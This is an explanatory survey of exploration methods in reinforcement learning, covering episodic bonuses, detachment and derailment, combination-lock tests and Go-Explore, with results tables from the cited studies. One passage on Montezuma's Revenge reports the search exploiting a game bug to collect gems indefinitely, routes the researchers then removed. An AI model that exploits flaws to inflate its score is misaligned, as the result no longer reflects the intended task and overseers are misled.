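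An episodic bonus is useful when each episode has a new map, because even an agent that has seen thousands of corridors and doors must search the current map to find the goal. The bonus also continues to reward walking through familiar places towards unexplored ones, which helps with the problem of losing the frontier.

An episodic bonus persists throughout training, so the training method has to keep it out of the final policy. Yuan and colleagues lower the bonus's weight. Never Give Up, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, instead trains a family of policies with different values of this weight, β, including zero. The policies share a network that takes β as an input. The exploratory policies keep collecting varied data, and the policy with β = 0 learns from that data to maximise only the task reward.

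Never Give Up's bonus combines novelty within the episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime, which RND measures. The lifetime part fades across episodes, but the episodic part resets at the start of each one, so the bonus does not vanish.

DeepMind's Agent57, also from 2020, uses separate networks to estimate the values of the task reward and the bonus. A controller chooses which policy to run in each episode, treating the policies as arms of a bandit and using a version of UCB based on recent task returns. It can therefore favour exploratory policies while they are helping and switch to others when they are not.

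Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, about 40 times as many as most of the 2018 RND agents used.

### Episodic bonuses and memory in 2026

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, from August 2026, tested when episodic bonuses help and when they interfere. It paired each of E3B, NovelD and no bonus with five kinds of neural memory and with a network without memory. All agents learned with PPO, the bonus weight was 0.03, and each combination had ten runs.

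In one task, the agent had to find and remember an invisible path. Stepping off it sent the agent back to the start, but the path stayed the same for the rest of the episode. The researchers trained agents for 20 million steps under four reward schemes. The table shows success rates near the end of training for two of the memory networks.

| Task reward | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet, E3B | GRU, no bonus | GRU, E3B |
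|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal only | 16% | 56% | 14% | 18% |
| Goal, plus a reward for progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 31% | 18% |
| Goal, plus a reward for returning to known squares | 7% | 55% | 3% | 18% |
| Goal, minus a penalty for each step off the path | 0% | 55% | 0% | 17% |

With E3B, each network's success rate was almost the same under all four schemes. The bonus helped agents when the task reward gave poor guidance, but hindered them when the reward for progress was already enough for them to learn the task. NovelD, which gives a bonus only on the first visit to an observation in each episode, interfered less. RetNet succeeded 78% of the time with NovelD and the reward for progress.

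The penalty did not change the best policy, because an agent that had learned the path could avoid it. But without a bonus, agents learned to stay on squares they had found to be safe and never reached the goal. Both bonuses solved this problem, even though NovelD's average bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty. A bonus therefore does not have to be larger than a penalty to move an agent away from a poor policy.

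The benefit also depended on memory. GRU gained little from E3B in the invisible-path task, and the network without memory fell from 6% to zero when the goal was the only reward. An agent that can't remember the path gains little from exploring it. In another task, the agent had to look for an object near the start and later use it to choose between two exits. With a narrow view, GRU succeeded 50% of the time without a bonus, no better than chance, and 92% with E3B. GRU could easily remember one object once the bonus had encouraged the agent to look for it.

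In the third task, reproducing a dictated sequence, neither bonus changed any network's success rate by more than eight percentage points. The agent had no control over which symbols it saw, so exploration could not help.

The experiments used small environments, a single learning algorithm and bonuses that stayed on throughout training. They do not show whether the agents rewarded for progress would have recovered if the bonus weight had fallen or a separate policy had learned the task.

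### Results on easy and hard Atari games

Researchers often develop bonuses on games chosen because they are hard to explore, which can hide the harm the bonuses do in other games. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested bonuses on 60 Atari games, including many where exploration is easy. They used the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, for every method and trained each agent for 200 million frames.

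The comparison agent and the agents with bonuses all used ε-greedy exploration, meaning they usually took the action with the highest estimated value but occasionally took a random one. The comparison agent therefore differed mainly in having no bonus. The table gives average scores for some of the games after 50 million frames.

| Game | No bonus | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 |
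| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 991 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 6,505 | 2,087 |
| Robotank | 62.2 | 4.6 | 62.0 |

By 200 million frames, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count averaged scores close to 5,000 in Montezuma's Revenge, well above the agent without a bonus. They had no such advantage in the six other sparse-reward games considered hard to explore. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in some and hurt by roughly as much in others.

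One possible explanation was that the researchers had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and the CTS pseudo-counts on five other games. Scores improved on those five, but neither method did better on easy games outside that set.

The low scores could come from a leftover bonus affecting the final policy, from slower learning, or from wasted exploration, and the study did not separate these effects. Rainbow may also have made the bonuses less useful, because it replays important transitions more often and so can learn from a rare success without an extra reward for repeating it. Chen and colleagues later ran a comparison with PPO instead of Rainbow and also found no overall advantage for RND.

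More training did not help much either. Ali Taïga and colleagues extended some runs to a billion frames, but most scores on the hard games levelled off or fell. In Montezuma's Revenge, only RND kept improving. The researchers suggest that once agents stop making progress, their bonuses may collapse, leaving only random actions, which are not enough to find anything new.

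## Detachment and derailment: how agents lose promising places

An agent that stops finding anything new may already have reached a promising place and lost it. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) named two ways this could happen, detachment and derailment, and introduced an algorithm designed to prevent both.

They describe detachment as the idea that an agent driven by a bonus "could become detached from the frontiers of high intrinsic reward". The frontier consists of the visited states from which the agent can reach unvisited ones. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) defines detachment more broadly as "losing track of interesting areas to explore from". An area is interesting if evidence, such as a low visit count, suggests that it could lead somewhere new. The algorithm loses track of an area if it stops trying to go there before exploring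 it thoroughly. This definition also covers agents without a bonus, which will almost certainly detach unless the task reward happens to lead them to the frontier.

In the 2021 definition, derailment occurs when "the exploratory mechanisms of the algorithm prevent it from returning to previously visited states". The 2019 definition is narrower and covers an agent that would benefit from returning to a promising state but whose random actions keep it from getting there. Both papers hypothesize that detachment and derailment explain why earlier algorithms explored poorly.

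### Two corridors

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate detachment with a start point between two mazes. Suppose each maze is a corridor of 100 steps. At every step, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Each state gives a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited it, and the agent's policy is a neural network.

1. The agent happens to go west. Each new state pays 1, which draws it further in. By the time it can reliably get halfway, it has visited each of the first 50 states about 400 times, and they pay 0.05.
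2. A few random actions take it east, where new states pay 1 again. The policy learns to go east. Over the next million steps, the agent visits all 100 states there 10,000 times, until they pay 0.01.
3. During those million steps, the network trains only on the east corridor. Networks often lose old skills when they train only on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The agent no longer knows the 50 actions that lead to the western frontier.
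4. Finding the frontier again by chance would take 50 correct choices in a row, which has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. The bonus that first taught the agent the route paid 1 for each new state, but now pays 0.05.

The western trail still gives a larger bonus than the exhausted east, so an agent with no other reward might slowly relearn to follow it. But if the agent has found a task reward of 0.1 per step in the east, the trail's bonus is too small to outweigh it. In the corridor, the same decay that freed the agent from a distraction in the earlier two-state example removes its reason to walk back towards 50 unexplored states. A state with 100 visits gets the same bonus whether it is a dead end or the only way to somewhere new.

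An agent can use up the bonus even while it is at the frontier. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that the agent may visit the nearby states repeatedly without ever taking the action that leads beyond them.

### What detachment requires

MBIE-EB's bonus shrinks at the same rate, but the agent would not lose track of the western frontier. Its model keeps the route, and the untried action at the end keeps its optimistic starting value, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Planning carries this value back along the 50 known steps, so going west is worth at least 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 60, from the start. A task reward of 0.1 per step has a discounted value of only 10, so the agent goes back west even though the trail yields almost nothing. The frontier would be worth less than the task only if it were more than 229 steps away, and that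 would be due to discounting rather than forgetting.

Decay therefore causes detachment only if the policy also forgets the route or the value estimates fail to carry the distant bonus back to the start. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes detachment to this combination, because agents struggle to maintain the right value for a distant area they are not currently visiting.

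Some methods that don't plan with a model are also protected. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) lists several optimistic, model-free versions of Q-learning that need a number of samples growing only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration can need a number that grows exponentially with the horizon, on the order of 10¹⁵ for 10 actions and 15 steps. The optimistic versions store a high value for each untried action in a table, where training on other states can't overwrite it.

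A replay buffer of old experience could also help a network retain what it learned, but only if it goes back far enough. In the corridor example, a buffer that held the last million transitions would contain nothing from the west by the time the agent had finished exploring the east. Ecoffet and colleagues also note that very large buffers can make training unstable.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar situation in *BeBold*, with four corridors of different lengths leading from the same starting point. The agents used Q-learning with a neural network and received no task reward. The table shows average visits over four runs.

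| Bonus | 40 steps long | 10 steps long | 30 steps long | 10 steps long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact visit counts | 66,000 | 8,000 | 23,000 | 13,000 |
| RND | 200 | 70,000 | 200 | 26,000 |
| BeBold with exact counts | 26,000 | 28,000 | 25,000 | 29,000 |

Single runs were even less balanced than these averages. With ordinary counts, the entropy of the visits averaged 1.06 bits. An even split among all the corridors would give 2 bits, and an even split between two would give 1 bit. Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent exhausts one long corridor, moves to a second, and returns to the first once the counts in the second have caught up. It can keep alternating between these two while neglecting the others.

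BeBold rewards the agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one. The bonus is 1/n for the new state minus 1/n for the old one, where n is the state's visit count. Along a corridor, these differences initially add up to about 1, whether the corridor has 10 states or 40, so the long corridor is no more attractive than the short one. An ordinary 1/n bonus would total 10 or 40. BeBold's bonus also fades to zero, so a decaying bonus can keep an agent exploring several frontiers if it is given mainly at the boundary between familiar and less familiar states. Both agents had exact counts, so inaccurate counting cannot explain the difference between them. But the experiment didn't include an agent with a table of values, so it does not show how much of the imbalance came from forgetting.

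### Bonuses that stay or come back

A persistent bonus could keep marking the route, but only if it were larger there than elsewhere. To compete with a task reward of 0.1 per step, the bonus in the western states would have to stay at about 0.1 per step, and the agent would then have the same reason to walk the corridor after exploring all of it. An uneven bonus that remains after exploration can therefore distort the final policy.

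A bonus could instead fade and then recover while the agent is away, as it does in Dyna-Q+. The agent would then keep returning to places with nothing left to find. If the bonus brings the agent back to a 100-step corridor once every 10,000 steps, one exhausted corridor takes up 1% of its time, and fifty take up half.

Ecoffet and colleagues object that an agent with a recovering bonus could repeat the same cycle of discovery and loss indefinitely. This is a serious problem if the agent has to relearn the whole route on every return. But an agent that gets a little further each time will eventually reach the end.

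Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *MADE*, proposed a bonus that recovers but still fades in the long run. In small environments it is proportional to

1/√(n × m),

where n is the total number of visits to a state-action pair and m is the number of visits among the agent's most recent steps. With n = 400 and m = 100, the bonus is 0.005. If the agent stays away until m has fallen to 1, the bonus rises to 0.05. With n = 10,000, it would recover only to 0.01, so the trips back become less attractive as the total count grows. The agent still needs a way to learn or remember the route.

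### Derailment and the choice of randomness

Agents with an exploration bonus usually take random actions too. The agent reaches new states through these random actions, and the bonus then encourages it to return to them. But it keeps taking random actions on the way back, when it needs to repeat the actions that got it there.

Suppose reaching a promising state takes an exact sequence of 100 steps, and a random action spoils each step with probability 0.05. The agent arrives only if no step is spoiled, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. At a rate of 0.01, it arrives 37% of the time. However, a lower rate also makes the agent explore less once it arrives. The table assumes the agent has 20 steps left after arriving and needs at least one random action to find something new.

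| Random actions per step | Arrives | Tries something new in the next 20 steps | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 64% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 37% | 18% | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |

No fixed rate does noticeably better than 6.7%. If the discovery takes three random actions instead of one, the best fixed rate succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that returned without random actions and then acted at random would avoid both problems. These figures assume that a single wrong action ruins the journey. Derailment matters less in the many environments where an agent can recover from a mistake.

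Starting with a high rate and lowering it during training does not remove the conflict. In this example, the agent reaches the distant state more than half the time only after the rate has dropped below 0.7%. By then it takes a random action about once every 145 steps, so it explores little once it arrives.

A policy that outputs probabilities could in principle learn to act predictably in familiar states and randomly elsewhere. Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that this happens reliably, because neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. Researchers commonly add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more actions. The bonus applies equally along the whole route, so raising it causes more derailment and lowering it leaves too little exploration at the end.

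The 2021 paper also tests for derailment with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus never earned the task reward in a billion frames. In all 20 runs it discovered how to touch the object and how to get its grippers around it. In 18 runs, however, it grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it. In one of the remaining two runs it never lifted the object, and in the other it lifted the object less than a tenth as often as it grasped it.

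Grasping states often had some of the lowest visit counts, and therefore some of the highest bonuses. The agent had an incentive to return to them but rarely managed to, as derailment predicts. In the corridor example, the agent instead lost its incentive to return. The evidence for derailment is indirect, because grasping is also harder to learn than touching, and the comparison did not test whether changing the amount of randomness would make the agent return more often.

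Derailment can also lead to detachment. An agent that rarely completes a route gets little practice at it, so its policy is more likely to forget it. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* (2022) treats the two as one problem. It reports that agents had difficulty revisiting promising states even with an exploration bonus, and that this difficulty grew with the distance to useful feedback.

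### The two-branched combination lock

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether agents would forget one frontier while exploring another. Their environment, the Bidirectional Diabolical Combination Lock, is a harsher version of the two corridors. The agent's first action takes it into one of two locks. At each level, one of ten actions leads onwards, and the other nine lead to a dead state from which the agent cannot recover.

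One lock ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2, but the agent can't tell at the start which is which. Each correct step carries a penalty of 1/H, where H is the length of the lock, while entering the dead state carries no penalty. An agent that has not yet reached the end of a lock therefore learns to enter the dead state quickly. To be sure of finding the better reward, it has to finish one lock, then go back and finish the other.

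The comparison included PPO without a bonus, PPO with an RND bonus, and PC-PG (Policy Cover-Policy Gradient), which keeps the policies that it has already learned. Together, these old policies form a policy cover. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It estimates how often the old policies, taken together, visit each state and action.
2. It assigns a bonus to the combinations that they rarely visit.
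3. It trains a new policy from starting points that the old policies reach. To get to one, it runs an old policy for a random number of steps.
4. It adds the new policy to the collection.

An old policy that leads deep into the first lock stays in the collection when a newer policy learns the second lock. The agent can therefore return to the first frontier without following a trail of bonuses or relearning the route. In the version with a theoretical guarantee, the bonus drops abruptly to zero once the old policies cover a state and action well enough. The agent can still reach the frontier after that because it stores the route separately from the bonus.

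That version also limits random exploration to unfamiliar places. Where some actions still have a bonus, the new policy chooses among them at random, and elsewhere it follows what it has learned. An agent needs this separation to avoid derailment, although an old policy may itself contain some randomness.

The table shows how often each method found the best reward in 20 runs.

| Method | 2 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels | 15 levels |
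|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with RND | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The RND bonus clearly helped the agent get through a lock. Random actions would complete 15 levels only once in 10¹⁵ attempts, yet the agent did as well with 15 levels as with 5. Its success rate in the longer locks is close to the 50% expected of an agent that finishes one lock and never the other. With 20 runs, the typical error in this rate is about 11 percentage points, so the differences between 40%, 50% and 55% could easily be due to chance.

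Maps of the agent's visits support this explanation. In the run that Agarwal and colleagues show, the RND agent reached the end of the lock that had the smaller reward. Its policy soon became almost deterministic, and it stopped exploring the other lock.

The policy's forgetting may not be the only cause. The networks received the lock, the position and the time step as separate parts of their input, so states in the two locks shared some inputs. Training the RND predictor on one lock could have lowered the bonus in the other before the agent explored it. A comparison with exact counts would have ruled this out. PC-PG also changed both the bonus and the starting points, so the success rates do not show how much each contributed.

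PC-PG did better than PPO with RND in two other environments, with five runs each. In a maze with no task reward, it visited much more of the maze over 10 million steps. In Mountain Car, it found a good policy in every run, while some RND runs failed.

### Later tests

In one test, the 2021 MADE paper compares three bonuses using exact counts on a lock with two actions and random transitions. It tries each bonus with value iteration, Q-learning, and a version of PPO that uses a learned model. The recovering bonus did better than an ordinary count bonus with all three algorithms. It did about as well as a bonus that also uses the variance of the estimated values, as the refined version of UCBVI does.

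Zhang and colleagues suggest that their bonus may reduce detachment and forgetting by drawing the agent back to neglected states. But the bonus also helped value iteration, which keeps its model in a table and doesn't forget routes the way a neural network does. Part of the gain must therefore come from something else, perhaps from dividing effort better among states the agent still remembers.

Researchers continue to use the lock. *DARLING* (2026) includes it in tests of agents whose environment changes during training. Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026), in *ReversedQ*, used a version with five actions and five steps to study how quickly an optimistic agent makes use of what it finds. They started from RandomizedQ, an algorithm with a proven limit on regret that explores using several randomised value estimates instead of an added bonus. They changed it in three ways:

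- Updating values from the end of each episode backwards lets news of a distant reward reach the start sooner. With updates in the usual order, the news moves back only one step per episode.
- Halving the starting values removes optimism beyond the highest return that the agent could earn.
- Updating the optimistic values at every step, and no longer resetting them periodically, lets the agent use and keep more of what it has learned.

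The table shows total reward, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, with 95% confidence intervals. The second environment is a chain of 20 states with a small reward at the start and a large one at the far end.

| Version | Lock (20 runs) | Chain (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| RandomizedQ | 9.5 ± 11.0 | 21.8 ± 1.1 |
| With backward updates | 21.6 ± 16.0 | 43.9 ± 1.9 |
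| With lower starting values | 47.4 ± 16.6 | 47.0 ± 3.4 |
| With prompt updates and no resets | 57.4 ± 1.3 | 20.7 ± 1.1 |
| With all three changes | 78.8 ± 0.8 | 61.8 ± 2.2 |

Backward updates doubled the score in the chain, where the large reward is many steps from the start. In the lock, the intervals with and without them overlap, so the benefit is uncertain. Prompt updates without resets made the largest difference in the lock but none in the chain. Miskala-Dinç and Prins attribute this to the lock's dead state, which ends the attempt after a single action based on an outdated value.

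These agents stored their values in tables, so they did not suffer the catastrophic forgetting that affects neural networks. Despite its guarantee, RandomizedQ earned little more reward in the lock than random behaviour. Even if an agent never permanently loses a frontier, it can take so long to propagate the frontier's value back to the start that it rarely benefits during a realistic run.

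## Go-Explore: remembering, returning, then exploring

Go-Explore begins exploring from a distant state, so it does not need information about a reward there to propagate back to the start first. Ecoffet and colleagues developed it at Uber AI Labs, and the original version uses no exploration bonus.

### How the algorithm works

Images rarely repeat exactly, so Go-Explore groups similar states into cells. Its list of known cells, the archive, contains only the starting state at first. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

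1. It chooses a cell from the archive, usually favouring cells that it has explored less.
2. It returns to that cell without taking exploratory actions on the way.
3. It explores from there. On Atari games, the agent takes 100 random actions, but repeats its previous action 95% of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. It adds each new cell it reaches to the archive, with the actions that led there, the score so far and a saved copy of the game.
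5. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the stored route.

The archive prevents detachment because exploring one area cannot erase the route to another. Returning without exploratory actions prevents derailment, and the agent can act with any amount of randomness once it arrives. Replacing routes makes the search depend on task score, since otherwise the archive would keep the first route to each place however badly it scored.

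The result is a fixed list of actions, which fails if anything in the game changes. A second phase, called robustification, trains a neural network to play well when the game is partly random. It uses the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen published in 2018. The agent starts near the end of a stored route and trains with PPO until its score at least matches the route's score from that point. The starting point then moves a little earlier, and the process repeats until the agent can play from the beginning.

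During this phase, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it chose. In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, training from a single route succeeded in 40% of attempts. Training from ten routes, each from a different exploration run, succeeded in all five attempts.

### Counts that guide the search

Ecoffet and colleagues gave each cell this weight in most of their 2021 experiments:

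weight = 1/√(n + 1)

Here n is the number of exploration rounds in which the agent has visited the cell. The probability of choosing a cell is its weight divided by the total weight of all cells. The formula for the weight is almost the same as the standard count bonus, but the agent never receives the weight as a reward.

Suppose Go-Explore's archive had the same counts as the earlier example of two corridors, about 400 for each of the 50 western states and 10,000 for each of the 100 eastern ones. Go-Explore would choose the cell at the western frontier about once in every 70 rounds, whatever the task reward in the east. If it then acted at random, its first step would have an even chance of moving forward, so it would find a new state about once in 140 rounds. The new cell would have about a one in six chance of being the next starting point.

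No cell's weight ever falls to zero, so the algorithm occasionally returns to places with nothing left to find. This wastes some exploration but doesn't directly distort the trained policy, as a persistent exploration bonus could, because the robustification phase trains the policy on task reward alone. The counts can still affect the policy indirectly by determining which routes the search finds.

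In videos of trained agents, Ecoffet and colleagues saw that Go-Explore's policies moved efficiently, while agents with exploration bonuses often jumped for no reason or went into dead ends. They suggested that methods with bonuses might also benefit from a final phase of training on task reward alone.

The 2019 selection rule was more complicated. For Montezuma's Revenge with cells made from images, a cell's weight was approximately

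1 + 0.1/√(times chosen) + 0.3/√(times seen),

with 0.001 added to each count to avoid dividing by zero. A cell that the agent had seen once and never chosen had a weight of about 4.5, while a thoroughly explored cell had a weight close to 1. The researchers also tuned the power of the count, and 0.5, the square root, came out best in every experiment. This matches the decay rate of the bonuses with guarantees, but here it is a result of tuning, not of a proof.

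Counts are not essential to the method. When the cells for Montezuma's Revenge included hand-picked information about the game, the best settings gave the counts no weight. The algorithm instead favoured cells with unexplored neighbours, cells where the agent held the most keys, and cells on the furthest level it had reached.

### Returning by restoring the game

The simplest way to return to a cell is to load a saved copy of the game. This requires a simulator that can save and restore its complete state, but it needs far fewer frames than replaying the route. With hand-picked cell information, the 2019 version took an average of 173 million frames to solve the first three levels of Montezuma's Revenge. Replaying every route from the start would have taken about 12 billion, or 70 times as many.

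Restoring a saved state can also preserve a lucky accident. Ecoffet and colleagues call this the busy-highway problem. Suppose a robot has to cross a busy road, and a safe bridge is some distance away. By saving its progress after each lucky step, the search can eventually find a way through the traffic. The archive then keeps this route instead of the one over the bridge because it is shorter. But the traffic is different every time, so there may be no policy that can cross the road reliably, in which case robustification fails.

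Giving the second phase a wider selection of routes could help if some of them use the bridge. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest repeating the search with different random events to learn which routes are reliable, but they did not test this. They report that unreliable routes were not a major obstacle in their experiments.

### Returning with a learned policy

The second way to return is to train a goal-conditioned policy, a network that receives a target cell along with its observation and tries to reach that cell. This method needs neither a simulator that can restore states nor a separate robustification phase. The policy is exposed to the environment's randomness throughout training, so if the traffic makes a route unreliable, the policy will usually fail to follow it.

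Go-Explore assumes that the agent can learn a reliable way back to states it has visited, which is not always possible. In poker, for example, no sequence of actions reliably leads to a hand with two aces.

Policies of this kind often struggle with distant targets, so the 2021 version gives the network the cells of the stored route as targets, one at a time. The agent can skip ahead by reaching any of the next few cells. It receives a reward of 1 for each target it reaches along the route and 3 for reaching the end. These rewards are added to the task reward, which is limited to between −2 and 2.

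The route rewards do not fade with experience, so this version's policy does not learn from task reward alone. The agent receives them for going where it is directed, however familiar the place is. After training, the researchers set the highest-scoring cell in the archive as the policy's goal. Its performance therefore depends on how well that cell's route suits the task.

The agent also needs some randomness to get past obstacles it has not yet mastered. To limit derailment, the 2021 version makes the policy more random only when the agent takes longer to reach the next target than the stored route did. Suppose the policy normally chooses between two actions with probabilities of 99% and 1%. The probability of the preferred action falls to about 91% when the agent is 100 steps late and to about 71% when it is 200 steps late. Once the agent reaches the target, the policy returns to normal.

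### Atari scores in 2019 and 2021

The 2021 experiments covered 11 Atari games that researchers considered hard to explore or on which earlier algorithms still scored below the average human. The table gives average scores for the version that restores saved games and makes its cells from images. The best earlier scores come from a comparison of 23 algorithms and variants, all tested in games that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action. Agent57, the DeepMind agent described earlier, was tested without these repeats.

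| Game | Best earlier score | Average human | Go-Explore | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 1,383 | 2,630 | 197,376 | 61,508 |
| Bowling | 69 | 160 | 260 | 251 |
| Centipede | 10,166 | 12,017 | 1,422,628 | 412,848 |
| Freeway | 34 | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,351 | 7,588 | 19,214 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 | 18,756 |
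| Private Eye | 26,364 | 69,571 | 95,756 | 79,717 |
| Skiing | −10,386 | −4,336 | −3,660 | −4,203 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 12,326 | 19,671 | 44,200 |
| Venture | 1,916 | 1,187 | 2,281 | 2,628 |

Across 11 games, Go-Explore beat the best earlier score in ten and matched it in Freeway, where both reached the maximum. It beat the average human in all 11, although only narrowly in Pitfall, and scored higher than Agent57 in seven.

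Ecoffet and colleagues ran the exploration phase on all 55 Atari games in a standard collection, without randomness, and found fixed lists of actions that beat the average human in every game. They trained policies for only the 11 games in the table, because the second phase required a lot of computation and other algorithms could already play the rest well.

Domain knowledge, meaning hand-picked information about the game, raised the scores much further. For Montezuma's Revenge, each cell recorded the agent's position, the room, the level and the keys it held. For Pitfall, each cell recorded only the position and room. Simple programs extracted this information from the screen, but the policies trained in the second phase still received only the images.

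| Version | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, cells from images | 43,763 | No reward found |
| 2019, domain knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2021, domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2021, domain knowledge and a learned return policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The human world record for Montezuma's Revenge was about 1.2 million at the time, and the highest possible score in Pitfall is 112,000. Every level of Montezuma's Revenge after the third is almost the same, so a policy that has learned the first three can keep going. When the researchers removed the time limit, one agent from 2021 often scored over 40 million. Such high scores reflect long, reliable play more than the discovery of new places.

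The search could also exploit bugs in a game. In 2019, 57 of 100 runs with image-based cells solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring route used a bug that let the agent stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training the policies, so the bug did not inflate the final scores.

A good route did not guarantee a good policy either. The best full-length routes in Pitfall averaged about 70,000 points, but the second phase could not learn them. Many rooms look nearly identical but require different actions, and the network may not have remembered which room it was in. The 2019 score of 59,494 came from policies trained on routes cut to half the length, and it exceeded the roughly 36,000 points that those routes scored.

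### The robot arm

The simulated robot arm from the previous section allows a closer comparison of the two uses of a count. The task had four possible target shelves, two of them behind latched doors. Cells recorded the gripper's position, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, where relevant, the positions of the door and latch.

Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves within 20 million frames. The second phase then produced reliable policies in 198 of 200 runs. The agent with a count bonus never earned the task reward and had found only a fraction of the cells after 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase used.

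Both methods used the same cells and nearly the same formula, 1/√n for the bonus and 1/√(n + 1) for the selection weight, so the result is good evidence that a count can be more useful for choosing where to start than as a reward. However, Go-Explore could restore the simulator with the object already in the gripper, while the bonus agent had to learn to grasp it again in every episode. The experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from this difference.

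### Is a resettable simulator an unfair advantage?

Most of the algorithms that Go-Explore beat in 2019 could not restore saved games, and many faced randomness throughout training. Ecoffet and colleagues reply by distinguishing problems where the agent must handle randomness from the beginning, such as learning directly in the real world, from those where only the final policy must. Researchers usually train robots in simulation first, and they have no reason to avoid saving and restoring the simulator if it leads to a better policy.

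This justifies the method for many practical uses, but it does not make the scores directly comparable, because an algorithm that has to play its way back to a distant room is solving a harder problem. Access to a simulator is not enough on its own, however, since classical tree search also had it and scored zero on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the search restarting its planning after every move, without keeping a record of the places it has already explored.

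The 2021 version with a learned return policy addresses the objection more directly. It scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, more than eight times the best earlier score, without restoring saved games, but it used domain knowledge. All the main results for Atari and the robot arm relied on a resettable simulator, domain knowledge or both, so they do not show how well Go-Explore works without either.

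### The choice of cells

A poor choice of cells can stop the search. In 2019, the image-based version shrank each frame to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey, settings chosen for Montezuma's Revenge. In Pitfall, these settings merged too many different states, and the search stopped after about 22 rooms without finding any reward. With twice as many shades, it found up to 30 rooms but ran out of memory.

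The hash codes described earlier involved the same trade-off between merging too many states and too few.

The 2021 version chooses the image size and number of shades automatically, and updates them as exploration continues. It tries different settings on a sample of recent frames and gives each a score of

evenness / √(|n/T − 1| + 1),

where n is the number of cells that the settings produce and T is the target number. Evenness is 1 if every cell contains the same number of frames and close to 0 if nearly all the frames are in one cell. Settings that spread the frames evenly over the target number of cells score 1. Settings that spread them evenly over five times as many score about 0.45.

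With these automatic settings, Go-Explore went from finding no reward in Pitfall to an average score of 6,954. With domain knowledge it scored 102,571, so the choice of cells still made a large difference. The automatic method also measures only how evenly it divides the images, not whether a small visual difference, such as holding a key, matters to the task.

### Billions of frames

For most games, the 2021 Atari scores took about 30 billion frames each, with 2 billion for each of ten exploration runs and another 10 billion for training the policy. That is about 15 times as many as most of the 2018 RND agents used, so the scores do not compare the methods with equal numbers of frames. However, the bonus methods did not always improve with more training.

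Ecoffet and colleagues compare Go-Explore's total frame count with the 100 billion frames that Agent57 used over its full training. They leave out the frames that Go-Explore skipped by restoring saved games, since anyone with a suitable simulator could skip them too. That is reasonable when such a simulator is available, but without one, Go-Explore would need far more frames to replay its routes. In the 2019 Pitfall experiment with domain knowledge, replaying them would have increased a run from 4 billion frames to more than a trillion.

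Frames also differ in how much computation they require. The exploration phase needs no neural network when it restores saved games and acts at random. In 2019, the runs with image-based cells that solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge did so in an average of 11 hours on one machine with 22 processor cores. Training the policy took about two and a half days on 16 graphics processors.

### Testing the parts separately

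Comparing Go-Explore with other algorithms does not show which of its parts produce the results. *First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) tested one part, exploration after arrival, by switching it on and off in the same agent. The agent used a learned policy to return to a place it had visited before. In one version the episode then ended, and in the other the agent continued with random actions.

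The researchers used three small grid worlds, a simulated robot arm and a maze with continuous movement. The extra exploration lasted half as long as the journey in the grid worlds, and 30 or 50 steps in the other two environments. They measured how well each agent could reach places throughout the environment, and counted the extra steps toward the total training steps.

Agents that continued exploring after reaching their targets did better in all five environments. In a four-room grid, the agent that stopped on arrival had barely entered the furthest room after 200,000 steps, while the other had explored the first three rooms thoroughly and begun to explore the last. In the robot-arm and maze tasks, the advantage appeared mainly in the middle of training. At first, neither agent could reach its targets, so neither could explore from them. By the end, both had discovered most of the environment.

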